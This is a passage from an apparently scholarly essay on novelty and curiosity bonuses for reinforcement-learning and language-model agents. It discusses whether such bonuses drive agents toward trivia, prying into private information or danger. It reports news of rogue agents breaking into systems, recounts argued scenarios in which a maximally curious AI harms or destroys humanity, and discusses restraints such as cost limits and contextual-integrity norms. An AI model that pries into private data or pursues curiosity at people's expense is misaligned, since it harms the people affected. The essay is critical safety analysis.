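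*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that bonuses of this kind fall to zero once the agent is certain enough about its environment. It keeps the idea behind *VIME* but plans several steps ahead and offers other ways to estimate information gain. One is to train several networks on the same data. Their predictions differ where data are scarce but settle on the same odds where the outcome is pure chance. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses this disagreement as the bonus for an agent that learns about driving, and compares the results with prediction error and random network distillation. *CIG* (2026) proposes a new form of information gain and compares it with all three.

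In any of these methods, someone has to choose what the agent's beliefs are about. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) trains an agent for a game with hidden settings and hidden relics. The bonus weights information about the settings and the relics separately, and both weights shrink from match to match. Separate weights are a small step towards a term for significance, but the designer has to set them and know beforehand that relics are worth finding.

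Designers of language-model agents have gone further in this direction. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, trained a model to answer questions by searching for documents. They rewarded the model according to how much a document raised the probability of the correct answer, and penalized it when a document lowered that probability. They had first considered rewarding any document that made the model's answers less varied, but a misleading document can do that too, by making the model confidently wrong. *CIGPO* (2026) gives a similar reward each time the model reads a piece of evidence, and uses a frozen copy of the model to measure the rise.

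With this reward and the question "Does the basement valve leak?", the building program would earn something for testing the valve and nothing for reading the directory or the diary. If the question were "Is this colleague ill?", probably only the diary would help. This reward does depend on what the information is for, but only because somebody wrote the question and already knew the answer. An agent that explores a building on its own has neither a question nor an answer to check against.

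### Where significance drops out

Random network distillation gives no fixed numbers for the building, but we can compare the other three bonuses directly by using surprise in place of prediction error and setting all weights to 1.

| Action | Surprise | Information gain | Count bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the display | 4 bits per tick, forever | 0 | 1 for each code at first sight, then less each time |
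| Read the whole directory | 4,000 bits, once | 4,000 bits, once | 1,000 |
| Read the whole diary | 4,000 bits, once | 4,000 bits, once | 1,000 |
| Test the valve | 0.47 bits on average, once | 0.47 bits on average, once | 1 |

A program that maximizes information gain will read all 2,000 entries before it tests the valve. If it has only 2,000 ticks, it will never test the valve, although only that test could show that somebody should call a plumber. The count bonus is the same for every unseen item. If a program using it chose among the entries and the valve at random, it would reach the valve after about 1,000 ticks on average.

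The formulas treat the directory and the diary alike because they use only counts, predictions and probabilities. The weights β and η don't fix this, because they multiply the bonuses for the diary and the valve by the same amount.

If the chance of a leak drops to 1 in 1,000, the test's average information gain falls to 0.011 bits, and it is still the same whether the pipe carries water or a poisonous gas. Safety inspectors spend much of their time checking for unlikely but serious faults, and a bonus based on information gain gives those checks some of the smallest rewards.

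A task reward works well for directing the program toward any fault the designer thought to list. Suppose the designer gives the program 10 points for finding a leak and sets the weight on information gain to 0.01. A directory entry is then worth 0.04, while the valve test is worth about 1, because it has a 10% chance of earning 10 points. Once the program has learned in training that the test can earn points, it will test the valve first. But designers add a bonus partly so that the agent will discover things they didn't foresee, and the task reward doesn't help with faults nobody listed.

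### Two kinds of blindness

A bonus can ignore whether there is anything to learn and whether what the agent learns matters. A bonus for surprise ignores both. It keeps rewarding the program for watching the display, even though there is nothing more to learn from it, and it gives the diary the same reward as the directory.

Reinforcement-learning researchers have worked mostly on the fact that novelty bonuses can reward an agent that isn't learning. They call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about an agent that can't stop watching static. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance and will remain. Information gain rewards only reductions in epistemic uncertainty, and rewarding disagreement between networks approximates this. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to reward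 the fall in prediction error after a training step. The error on static stays the same, so the bonus is zero. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this remedy in 1991, shortly after he had proposed rewarding prediction error itself.

A count bonus doesn't solve the problem. It fades for the lobby display only because there are just 16 codes. If the display showed ten codes at a time, there would be about a trillion combinations, so almost every tick would bring one the program had never seen and earn a bonus of 1.

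None of these remedies makes the bonus take significance into account. Each gives a better estimate of how much the agent has learned, but even a perfect estimate could treat the diary and the directory alike. Novelty bonuses for language models have the same problem. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a model can raise some of these scores by producing incoherent text, and it remains an open question whether the more careful ones capture "meaningful novelty".

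A bonus that rewards learning but still ignores significance can be worse than one that rewards surprise. A program that maximizes surprise may spend all its time in the lobby, where it wastes electricity but harms nobody. A program that maximizes information gain has no reason to stay there and, given enough time, will read the whole diary.

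## Do novelty bonuses lead agents to trivial information?

The office program that reads 2,000 entries before it tests a valve is hypothetical. Researchers have also trained real agents on novelty bonuses, and what those agents sought out depended heavily on what their environment contained.

### Curiosity and game scores

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on a novelty bonus alone in 54 simulated environments. Forty-eight were Atari video games, and the rest included *Super Mario Bros.*, two mazes and a walking robot. The bonus was the prediction error that Pathak and colleagues had used. The agents never received the game score, which the researchers recorded only to measure how well they played. The researchers also hid the end of each game from the agents, because that signal can reveal the task. In some games, a point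 for every moment alive is enough reward for an agent to score well.

With features that mainly capture whatever reveals the agent's own actions, the agent outscored one that pressed buttons at random in 75% of the Atari games. With features from a random network, it did so in 70%. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and beat bosses.

In the Atari game *Breakout*, the actions that raise the score also raise the novelty bonus. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and earns points for each brick that disappears. Each missing brick also leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict and so earns a larger bonus. When the player runs out of lives, the full wall comes back. The agent has seen it many times and can predict it well, so it earns a larger bonus by staying alive.

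Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens so often because game designers are good at leading players from one challenge to the next. Office buildings and the internet aren't designed that way. Playing better than a random agent is also a low standard, and in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent did worse than a random one.

When one curious agent controlled both paddles in *Pong*, a game in which two players hit a ball back and forth, the same bonus gave neither side a reason to win. The rallies grew longer until they broke the program running the game, which began to cycle through background colours.

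### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues didn't see their agents get stuck on random noise in the games, so they built an environment to test the noisy-TV problem directly. They started with a maze of nine rooms, where the agent begins in the room farthest from the goal. Its only task reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also got a novelty bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

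The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action, which switched it to a random channel. The agent cannot learn to predict the next channel, so the bonus never fades. The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features. Some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently, but only after much longer training.

Pathak and colleagues' features ignore leaves moving in a breeze, which move regardless of what the agent does. The features presumably didn't help because a new channel is evidence that the agent has just pressed the button.

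An agent changing channels resembles Heidegger's restless onlookers, for whom any other unfamiliar sight would do as well. Its observations are arguably worth less than trivial knowledge, because someone who counts the grains of sand in a patch of desert learns how many there are, but the agent can't use the channels it has seen to predict the next one.

### An alarm and a display

The television experiment can't show whether the bonus or the training was at fault, since a better learning algorithm might have found the goal sooner. Viteri and colleagues avoid this problem by working out what an agent would do if it maximized its reward perfectly.

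The agent in their alarm machine chooses at the start between two permanent modes. If it inspects, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. If it plays, it isn't told this, but it can set the digit on the display with its buttons, while a coin flip determines the colour. In both modes it can observe the alarm, which will ring once after an unknown delay or not at all.

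To compare two ways of acting, Viteri and colleagues ask whether the record left by one could be used to forge the record left by the other. For example, you can forge a playing agent's log from an inspecting agent's log. You follow the playing agent's rule for pressing buttons, flip coins for the colours, and copy the alarm entries from the inspecting agent's log. The forgery will have the same probabilities as a real log, whatever the alarm is going to do.

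Forging in the other direction fails. The forger has the playing agent's log and must make up the report that inspection would have given. This is easy if the alarm has already rung. But if it has been silent for a thousand ticks, it may ring on the next tick or never, and the forger can only guess. Waiting longer doesn't remove the problem, because the delay could always be longer. In the worst case, a forger who guesses is wrong half the time. If the agent inspects with probability s, the smallest worst-case error is (1 − s)/2, which is zero only if the agent always inspects.

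By this test, inspecting is strictly better than playing. The rewards that nevertheless favour playing do so for different reasons.

With a count bonus, an inspecting agent sees almost nothing but a blank display and a silent alarm. Both count as the same observation, so the bonus shrinks each time the agent sees it again. Over 100 observations, the inspecting agent earns at most about 20, while an agent that plays can earn about 30.

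A bonus for surprise also favours playing. The inspection report and the random colour that comes with it carry 2 bits of surprise. The playing agent also gets 2 bits at the start, from a random digit and colour. After that, the coin flip for the colour gives it another bit at every other tick, forever, while the inspecting agent's display shows nothing.

Empowerment rewards an agent for how much its actions can influence what it will observe. Designers also use it as an intrinsic reward, though it isn't a novelty bonus. The buttons change the digit on a working display and do nothing once the display is off, so an agent that maximizes empowerment keeps the display on and never inspects, even when it has nothing left to learn from the display.

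The same paper analyses three other intrinsic rewards, each in its own small environment where one action reveals an unknown fact. The best policies never take that action under a reward for spreading visits evenly over different situations. They take it a third of the time under a reward for varied actions and outcomes, and at most half the time under a reward for learning distinguishable skills.

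Information gain does much better. The inspection report provides one bit immediately, so an agent that maximizes its information gain over a fixed number of steps will inspect. So will an agent that discounts later rewards, counting them for less than earlier ones. The result changes only if the agent adds up its rewards over an endless future without discounting. Suppose the alarm is equally likely to ring or not, and each extra tick of delay is half as likely as the one before. Learning whether it rings then gives one bit, and learning when it rings gives one more bit on average. A playing agent that waits forever also gains both bits, because a long silence makes it almost certain that the alarm won't ring. The totals are equal, so the reward gives the agent no reason to inspect.

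The way a reward measures learning can also lead an agent to choose less information. Suppose an agent can either learn four yes-or-no facts at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain is correctly higher for the first option, at 4 bits compared with 3. But if the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, learning all four at once earns 1.875 and learning three in stages earns 3. The agent would choose the second option because it would update its probabilities more often.

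Viteri and colleagues also prove a result in favour of information gain. If there are finitely many ways the world could be, and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability, then a policy whose evidence is strictly better by their test always has higher total information gain. The proof covers exact information gain, not the approximations that designers use.

They then compared several objectives on 22 sets of very small environments, each containing four or eight possible worlds. For each objective, they calculated the best three-step policy without any training. They scored the policy by how well its log could reproduce the log of a four-step plan, using the worst result among all 32,768 possible plans. An objective that directly minimized the average forging error did better than a reward for squared changes in belief in 18 of the 22 sets, tied in two and did worse in two.

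This is weaker support for the new objective than it seems. One variant minimized the largest error while earning at least as much of the belief reward. It beat the average-error policy in 15 sets and lost in six. In 21 of the 22 pairs, neither policy's log could reproduce the other's, so each had learned something the other had missed. Viteri and colleagues say they designed the comparisons after looking at the cases, and that an earlier version of the test produced no wins. They don't claim that any of the objectives is best in general.

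### What the test leaves out

The forging test gives a precise reason to condemn staring at noise, since anybody who knows the rule can make up the noise afterwards, but no reason to condemn learning something trivial. Nobody can make up the correct entries in the staff directory without reading them, so an agent that has read the directory has better evidence than an otherwise identical agent that hasn't. The same is true of an agent that has counted the bricks in the wall.

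In one of the paper's examples, the agent's first action reveals one of two unknown facts and makes the other permanently unavailable. The forging test ranks no choice above another, because neither fact can stand in for the other. This holds even if one fact is a colleague's room number and the other is whether the basement valve leaks. If the agent has time to learn both, the test ranks policies that learn both highest, regardless of the order.

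Viteri and colleagues turn their test into a single score by taking a weighted sum of the errors for many pieces of evidence. A designer could give the valve a large weight and the room number a tiny one. The mathematics works for any positive weights that add up to one, so the designer would need some other basis for choosing them.

### Fading, task rewards and breadth

The bonus for reading the directory runs out after 1,000 entries, but an agent on the internet will never run out of unfamiliar pages. Designers also don't always want the bonus to fade. Li and colleagues found that the success rate rose after each of the resets that made familiar scenes earn a bonus again. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, bonuses that persist can also keep an agent exploring what it already understands well.

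Because a novelty bonus fades, it gives the agent a reason to leave whatever it has just seen, which makes the charge of restlessness harder to answer. Heidegger saw a similar restlessness in curiosity. But a bonus based on prediction error lasts as long as the agent keeps making errors, so the agent should stay longer with a difficult subject than an easy one. This is closer to the tenacity that Schmitt and Lahroodi value in curious people. A count bonus gives no such reason to stay, since it shrinks on a second look whether or not the agent understood what it saw the first time.

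The defender could also point out that designers rarely use a bonus by itself. The agents in the maze without a television needed both the bonus and the goal reward, and in a preliminary test on five Atari games with sparse scores, adding a small bonus improved the results in four. However, Li and colleagues found that success rates peaked when the weight on the bonus was between 0.1 and 0.3. A weight of 0.5 distracted the agent, and with too low a weight it didn't get past the obstacles.

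Some designers therefore limit the bonus directly. In *CDE* (2025), a language model gets a bonus for answers that it finds surprising, but the bonus can't exceed a fixed fraction of the task reward, so that the model doesn't trade quality for novelty. *ExTra* (2026) describes a stricter method that, like Punjwani and Goldblum's, gives the bonus only to correct answers.

The best defence of novelty bonuses is that broad exploration finds things no one knew to look for. Oudeyer's robot had no information in advance that the joystick mattered, and the agents in Burda's maze never found the goal when their only reward was for reaching it. In both cases, though, the important thing was close enough that an agent trying everything would come across it. Exploration can stall when one of the things the agent tries, like the television, never stops being new.

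### What language-model agents looked for

These results come from games and small invented machines. Recent agents built on language models can explore much richer environments, but few experiments test how curiosity affects them there. Bonuses that reward only variety in a model's own answers, which Amayuelas and colleagues decline to call curious, can't show what an agent would look for in the world.

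In *ScreenExplorer*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to operate an ordinary computer desktop with a mouse and keyboard. They gave it no task except to explore as much as possible. Its reward was higher when the screen changed a lot after an action, when later screens differed from earlier ones, and when a second model failed to predict what would appear. The model was also rewarded for describing its intentions in terms that matched the screen.

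Training made the agent much better at finding varied screens, raising their average diversity score from 0.21 to 0.51. The published examples of its stated intentions include opening a news story about hail in Beijing, reading about the Chinese women's volleyball team, and looking at a hair dryer, a gaming headset and some skinny jeans, which it considered adding to the cart. It also opened a story about a blogger ordered to apologise and pay 60,000 yuan for insulting the phone company Xiaomi and its founder. This browsing seems similar to the magazine reading of Mary, the gifted scientist in Manson's example.

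The examples don't prove that the bonus made the agent prefer trivia, because a web browser mostly offers news and shopping sites to someone with no purpose. The untrained model isn't a useful comparison either, because it clicked almost at random and rarely opened anything. But Niu and colleagues also report that their agents got stuck on things that are always new, such as the first item in a news feed or a video site, which is the noisy television problem on a real desktop. The researchers measured only how diverse the screens were, so the experiment can't show whether the agent found anything useful.

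The reward for an immediate change of screen encourages restlessness, since the agent earns more by turning to a completely different page than by reading on. But the reward also seems to have been necessary, because when the researchers removed it, the agent learned to open the browser but then often repeated actions that had no effect.

In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) did ask people about usefulness. Given a dataset, their system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and then chooses what to test next. It estimates the language model's belief in each hypothesis by asking the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the results. The system earns a reward when the results shift that belief from probably true to probably false, or the reverse.

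The researchers compared this reward with three others, each based on asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with advanced degrees in science and engineering then rated the findings. They were surprised by 67% of the findings produced by rewarding changes in belief, but by only 11% to 21% of those produced by the other rewards. They rated the findings about equally interesting (0.73, against 0.73 to 0.76) and equally useful (0.79, against 0.78 to 0.80).

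Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The raters may also have been easy to please, since they approved of more than 70% of the findings under every reward. The datasets came from real research in fields such as biology and economics, so even an idle question about them was likely to seem serious. The result gives no support to the hope that surprising findings will also be significant, though it doesn't show that surprise leads to trivia either.

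In *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote theories of how a simple text game worked and used them to predict what would happen next, while a separate agent played the game to collect evidence. In the game, water makes seeds grow, and grown plants feed baby animals. One version of the agent earned a bonus for events that the model predicted badly. It learned to grow plants and animals, and its evidence improved the model's predictions. Without any theories, the correct outcome of watering a seed was never among the model's three best guesses, but with them it was there 74% of the time.

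Another version earned a bonus for learning progress, one of the remedies for the noisy television. The researchers measured progress by how much the model's predictions had changed since the last set of theories. This agent mostly walked from one object to another, and the figure for watering a seed was 3%. Progress on single events is hard to estimate reliably, and the agent did better when the researchers sorted the events into six kinds and measured progress on each kind, thereby telling it which differences between events mattered.

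The success of the bonus for bad predictions may not carry over to other settings. Levy and colleagues explain that growing an animal takes more words to describe than walking, which makes it harder for a language model to predict. The most important events in the game were therefore also the most surprising, but the researchers don't expect this to hold in more complex environments. When they changed the wording of the game, the theories no longer helped the model predict growth.

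Language-model agents can also be too incurious. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) describes tests in which agents came across complete solutions to their tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. On another test, AppWorld, agents read that a certain command would return the full solution in over 90% of attempts, but tried the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer attributes this to a failure to react to unexpected information. The set-ups that made agents most likely to follow up such discoveries also scored best on the ordinary versions of the tests, but even those agents ignored the solution most of the time.

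## Do novelty bonuses lead agents to pry or do harm, and what could restrain them?

An agent that spends its time on volleyball news wastes electricity and does little other damage. It would be worse if a novelty bonus led an agent to read what people want to keep private, as the imaginary office program did when it had enough time to finish the colleague's diary. The argument that bonuses have this effect goes like this:

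1. People guard private information, so an agent seldom observes it.
2. The less often an agent has observed something, the larger its bonus for observing it.
3. The bonus has no term for consent, for the means the agent uses, or for the harm it does.
4. So where an agent can get at private information cheaply, it earns at least as much from a diary as from a public directory.

### Is private information especially rewarding?

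A novelty bonus depends on what is rare in the agent's own experience, so guarded material doesn't bring a larger bonus just because few others have seen it. To a program that has just started work in a building, each entry in the public directory is as new as each entry in a private diary. The diary becomes less familiar than the directory only after the program has read the directory. An agent would therefore turn to private material mainly after it had used up the public material.

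A language model, by contrast, learns from a huge amount of public text before it explores anything. It can probably predict much of a well-known encyclopedia article, but it has never seen an employee's letters. Private information isn't always surprising, though. Most diaries record meals, weather and tiredness, which a model trained on many published diaries would predict well. A public page about the chemistry of pottery glazes could easily earn a larger bonus.

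An information-gain bonus may reward an agent very little for learning the secrets people care about most. If one colleague in a hundred has a serious illness, learning whether a particular colleague is ill yields 0.08 bits on average, compared with 4 bits for a directory entry. Unlike Plutarch's busybodies, who want bad news about their neighbours, an agent with a novelty bonus is indifferent between public and private information. That indifference leads to prying only if nothing else stops it.

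The standard formulas for novelty bonuses do leave out consent, means and harm. The means can even add to the reward. A program that guesses a colleague's password earns a bonus for each new screen it sees, from the inbox to the folders to the messages. Failed guesses soon stop earning anything because they all bring up the same error message.

A lock does little to deter a patient program. Suppose the diary is in a locked cabinet, and the program needs 1,000 ticks to open it, during which it learns nothing. Opening the cabinet and reading the diary would still yield 2 bits per tick on average, so the program would do it once it had finished the directory. Most agents are less patient because their designers discount later rewards. Burda and colleagues discounted the bonus by 1% per tick in most of their experiments on random network distillation. At that rate, the locked diary is worth only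 about 0.017 bits to the program at the start, so even a tiny penalty for tampering with the cabinet would deter it.

Burda and colleagues' agents struggled to finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has four keys and six doors. Each key works only once, so to finish, the player must save two keys for the last two doors instead of opening easier doors that give points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to teach the agents to do this, and they succeeded only rarely, by chance. Language-model agents can now carry out much longer plans, so designers can't count on an agent's lack of foresight to keep it out of a locked cabinet.

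Novelty bonuses fade with repetition, but this does little to protect privacy. Jerry, the neighbour in Manson's example, loses his privacy the first time somebody reads that he has cancer, regardless of the bonus for reading it again. New messages also keep arriving in an inbox, so an agent with access to one may never run out of unfamiliar things to read.

A task reward can outweigh the bonus, as it did when the office program could earn 10 points for finding a leak. This works only while the agent still has points to earn. Some tasks also reward prying directly. For example, if somebody asks the program whether a colleague is ill, the diary is probably the best place to look.

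Designers normally use the bonus only in training, so a trained agent no longer receives it for new observations. The agent may still have the habit of opening whatever it hasn't opened before. The formulas can't show how strong that habit would be, or whether an agent that learned it in a maze would carry it over to an office.

The formulas therefore support the claim of indifference, and the rest is inference. The experiments described so far don't test that inference, because games and mazes contain nothing private, and the pages that Niu and colleagues reported their desktop agent opening were public news and shopping sites. Language-model agents did break into other people's systems in 2026, but *What OpenAI’s rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes one break-in to an agent's aggressive pursuit of its set task. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents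 by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026), which covers the hearing on the breach of an Australian Medicare data portal, doesn't mention an exploration bonus.

### Playing with danger

There is some evidence that a novelty bonus can attract agents to danger. Burda and colleagues found that once an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with objects that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*.

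Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that dangerous situations are hard to get into, so the agent's past experience contains few examples of them and the bonus stays high. This matches the first two steps of the argument about prying, except that danger rather than secrecy keeps the observation rare. But skulls, laser gates and disappearing bridges all move or change while much of the rest of the room stays the same, so they might instead attract the agent for that reason, even if they were harmless. Testing this would require putting a harmless moving object next to a deadly one and seeing whether the agent preferred the deadly one.

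The bonus also rose sharply at dangerous moments. In one game that Burda and colleagues recorded, it spiked four times when the agent lost a life and eight times when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy. The bonus itself includes no penalty for losing a life.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" does not cut off the novelty bonus when a game ends, and it explains this with the example of a player called Alice. Alice is trying a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room, and she will probably lose the game in the attempt. If she treated the end of the game as the end of all discovery, she might be too cautious to try, when losing only means replaying the familiar early part. Agents trained on the bonus alone explored more rooms when their returns included bonuses from later games, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

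This is a sensible way to explore a video game, because the game always starts again. But an agent that learned in a simulator that accidents only waste a little time would have learned the wrong lesson for working in a real chemical plant, which doesn't reset after an accident.

The same sort of bonus can also make an agent careful, as it did in *Breakout*, where losing sent the agent back to a familiar wall of bricks. In both games, death matters to the agent only because it changes what the agent observes next. The agent can't hurt anybody else in either game, so these results aren't direct evidence about harm to others. Manson's virtuous inquirer may take risks, but not needless ones. If the danger were real, nothing the agent could learn from one more jump over the skull would justify it.

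### Would a curious AI spare people because they are interesting?

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. When he founded xAI in 2023, he said that a "maximally curious" AI, one trying to understand the universe, would be on humanity's side because humanity is more interesting than its absence, and that Earth is much more interesting than Mars. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes and replies to these remarks. Musk preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI taught a set of values could flip to the opposite ones.

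Musk still held this view in an interview recorded in August 2026 and broadcast that October. He said that an AI curious about life and the universe might prefer to see humanity keep developing and spread to other planets, according to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report. He compared people's future position to that of chimpanzees, whom humans mostly leave alone in the forest. In longer extracts published in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he names the pursuit of truth, together with curiosity, as the most important principle for making AI safe.

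Alexander likes the idea of an AI that wants to understand the universe, but thinks that goal isn't enough on its own. He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or it might make half of humanity suffer and let the other half flourish as a control group.

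A curious AI might also lose interest in people. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as testing how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI might likewise decide that it was more efficient to dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then run simulations. Even if people stayed interesting for a thousand years, he writes, the AI might then find intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

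The bonuses researchers actually use make this problem worse. An AI that maximized information gain would get less reward from people as it learned how they behave, and one that maximized surprise would prefer random noise, which is harder to predict. Alexander similarly imagines an AI that values complexity and replaces humans with noise. Musk could answer that people keep inventing things, so nobody could ever finish learning about them. That may be true, but it would protect people only if the AI also learned more from them than from anything else it could do with the same planet.

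*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, criticises Musk's plan on this ground. Its online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, argues that a superintelligent AI that cared about truth above everything else would kill us, because healthy, free people aren't an efficient way to produce truths. This argument assumes that the AI would pursue its one aim without limit. An AI that cared moderately about truth and also about other things might leave people alone, but its concern for those other things would be much of the reason.

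The best defence of Musk's view is probably that people are interesting because of what they do when nobody controls them. An ecologist who wants to know how wolves live learns little from a wolf in a cage. An AI that was curious about the future of human civilisation would have a similar reason not to interfere. But this gives the ecologist no reason to help the wolves. If a disease broke out in the pack, she might learn more by letting it spread. And even without interfering, an AI this curious about people would have a reason to invade their privacy by watching them constantly and reading all their letters.

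Finding someone interesting doesn't imply caring about them. In Fabre's example, two academics who discuss their colleague's marriage to pass the time are interested in her. The psychiatrists whom Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies praise are interested in their patients too, but they also want them to get better, which is why their questions are welcome. Curiosity can support care, since a doctor who is curious about a patient may notice more. But it can't replace care, because a curious person might be just as happy with an answer that is terrible for the person it concerns.

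Musk's comparison with chimpanzees shows the difference. People leave many chimpanzees alone, but they have kept some in laboratories because they found them interesting, and cleared the forests where others lived because they wanted the land. Where chimpanzees are safe, it is usually because someone decided they should be.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could build a maximally curious AI on purpose. If xAI rewarded an AI whenever it did something that looked curious, the AI might uncover lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, send probes to Neptune's moons, and pass every test. But it might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, with some weight for how interesting people find them, which would produce the same behaviour in training. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, since it could be completely certain of every fact about the empty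 space left behind. Alexander says this objection applies to other aims as well, so it isn't a reason to prefer kindness or obedience to curiosity.

He prefers obedience because an owner can order an obedient AI to be curious and tell it to stop when it starts cutting people open, whereas nobody can tell an AI that is simply curious to stop. So an agent's curiosity is safer when something outside that curiosity can override it.

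### A limit on harm

One way to override it is to give the agent a separate measure of harm and a limit on that measure. Researchers call the result a constrained Markov decision process:

maximize E[r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here r is the reward at each step, including any novelty bonus, and c is the cost at each step, a measure of whatever the designer wants to prevent. E is the expected value, or average over many runs. The agent may collect as much reward as it can, provided its average total cost stays at or below the limit d.

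The simplest alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. If the penalty is 3 bits per diary entry, the office program still gains 1 bit from each entry, so it reads the diary. A penalty of 5 bits stops it. But if the colleague later starts writing in a richer code with 64 possibilities, each entry yields 6 bits and the program starts reading again. The designer therefore has to guess in advance how many bits an entry could yield.

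A common way to enforce a limit on cost is to adjust the penalty automatically. The agent trains on r − λc, the reward minus the cost weighted by λ (lambda), which starts at zero. Training raises λ whenever the average cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under the limit. Suppose reading a diary entry has a cost of 1 and the limit is zero. The program reads the diary at first because each entry is worth 4 bits, and λ rises each time it does. Once λ passes 4, the penalty exceeds the reward and the program stops. If the entries became worth 6 bits and training continued, λ would climb past 6.

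In this method, however, the program has to read diaries to learn not to read them. That is acceptable if the training diaries are invented, but not if they belong to a real colleague. Designers can avoid the problem by blocking the action, for example by withholding the password. This is the safest restraint when the agent doesn't need access, but an assistant that answers somebody's email has to read it.

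A limit on the average can also allow rare disasters. If d is 10, the program meets the limit by reading ten diary entries on every run, or by reading all 1,000 on one run in a hundred and none on the others. The colleague would probably object to both, but the average would be little comfort if the program read the whole diary on this run. Designers can limit the worst case instead, but this makes the agent more cautious.

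The harder problem is deciding what counts as harm. Manson mentions the scientists who discovered ionizing radiation, whose work endangered people in or near their laboratories at a time when nobody knew of the danger. No list of forbidden harms written in advance would have included it. This is a particular problem for curious agents, because some of the unforeseen things they find will be dangerous.

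The designer also can't just penalize an agent for looking into anything that somebody wants to hide. *Epistemic restraint and the vice of curiosity* describes a journalist who looks into the finances of a Russian oligarch. The oligarch wants his finances to stay secret, but the journalist is prying only if the oligarch has a legitimate interest in that secrecy.

### Norms about who may learn what

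The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to tell legitimate secrets from others. She distinguishes privacy from secrecy, because people share personal information all the time and object when it goes somewhere it shouldn't. Every setting, such as medicine, school or friendship, has its own norms for how information should move. Each norm specifies five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence, with consent or as the law requires.

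A patient who tells her doctor about her depression expects the doctor to keep it confidential. If the doctor tells her employer, the subject and the information are the same, but the recipient and the terms are different, and the doctor has broken the norm of confidentiality. Most patients would accept the doctor consulting a specialist. A rule that only marked health information as private would treat the employer and the specialist alike.

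Existing norms aren't always good. At Brown University, cleaners kept scrubbing women's warnings off the library wall, and an expectation that people keep quiet about such things protected the men the warnings named. Nissenbaum treats established norms as a starting point and allows people to argue that a new flow of information would better serve the purposes of the setting. This can allow a journalist to investigate an oligarch, but someone still has to make the case successfully, and an agent can't look up the answer.

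*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models respect such norms. Its invented users each have more than 100 personal details stored in an assistant's memory, and each detail is essential for some tasks but inappropriate to share in others. The leading models of the time disclosed as many as 69% of the details they should have withheld. OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed only 0.1% on a single task, but 9.6% over 40 tasks. That rose to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model leaked different details on different runs. Asking the models to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, since they tended to share either everything or nothing.

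Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with training. Using only about 700 invented examples, they rewarded a model for following norms about sharing information, so that it scored best when it passed on what a task required and withheld the rest. The model made substantially fewer inappropriate disclosures and still did its tasks well. The improvement carried over to a separate test that the model hadn't trained on.

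These studies suggest that designers can train agents on norms about information. But both concern what a model passes on when it already has the information. Tom went wrong earlier, when he decided to read his neighbour's diary. An assistant could open files it had no reason to open and still pass every test of discretion, as long as it told nobody what was in them. Neither team gave its models a novelty bonus, so the results can't show whether trained discretion would last if the models had one.

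### What the restraints leave out

Manson judges an inquiry by its content, process, purpose and social context, and the two restraints cover these unevenly. Both can protect content, since a designer can attach a cost to certain files, and Nissenbaum's norms specify the kind of information and the person it is about. A cost works better for process because it can cover a broken lock, a dangerous experiment or a needless jump over a skull. Contextual integrity applies only to how information moves, so the man who swallowed a possible poison did not violate it.

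Purpose is harder to account for. A penalty that depends only on the agent's actions will be the same for both of Manson's chemists, the one who wanted a cure and the one who worked for torturers. Nissenbaum's terms can include a purpose, as when a hospital may use a patient's records only for her treatment. But applying such a term requires knowing what the agent's user intends, and the user may lie.

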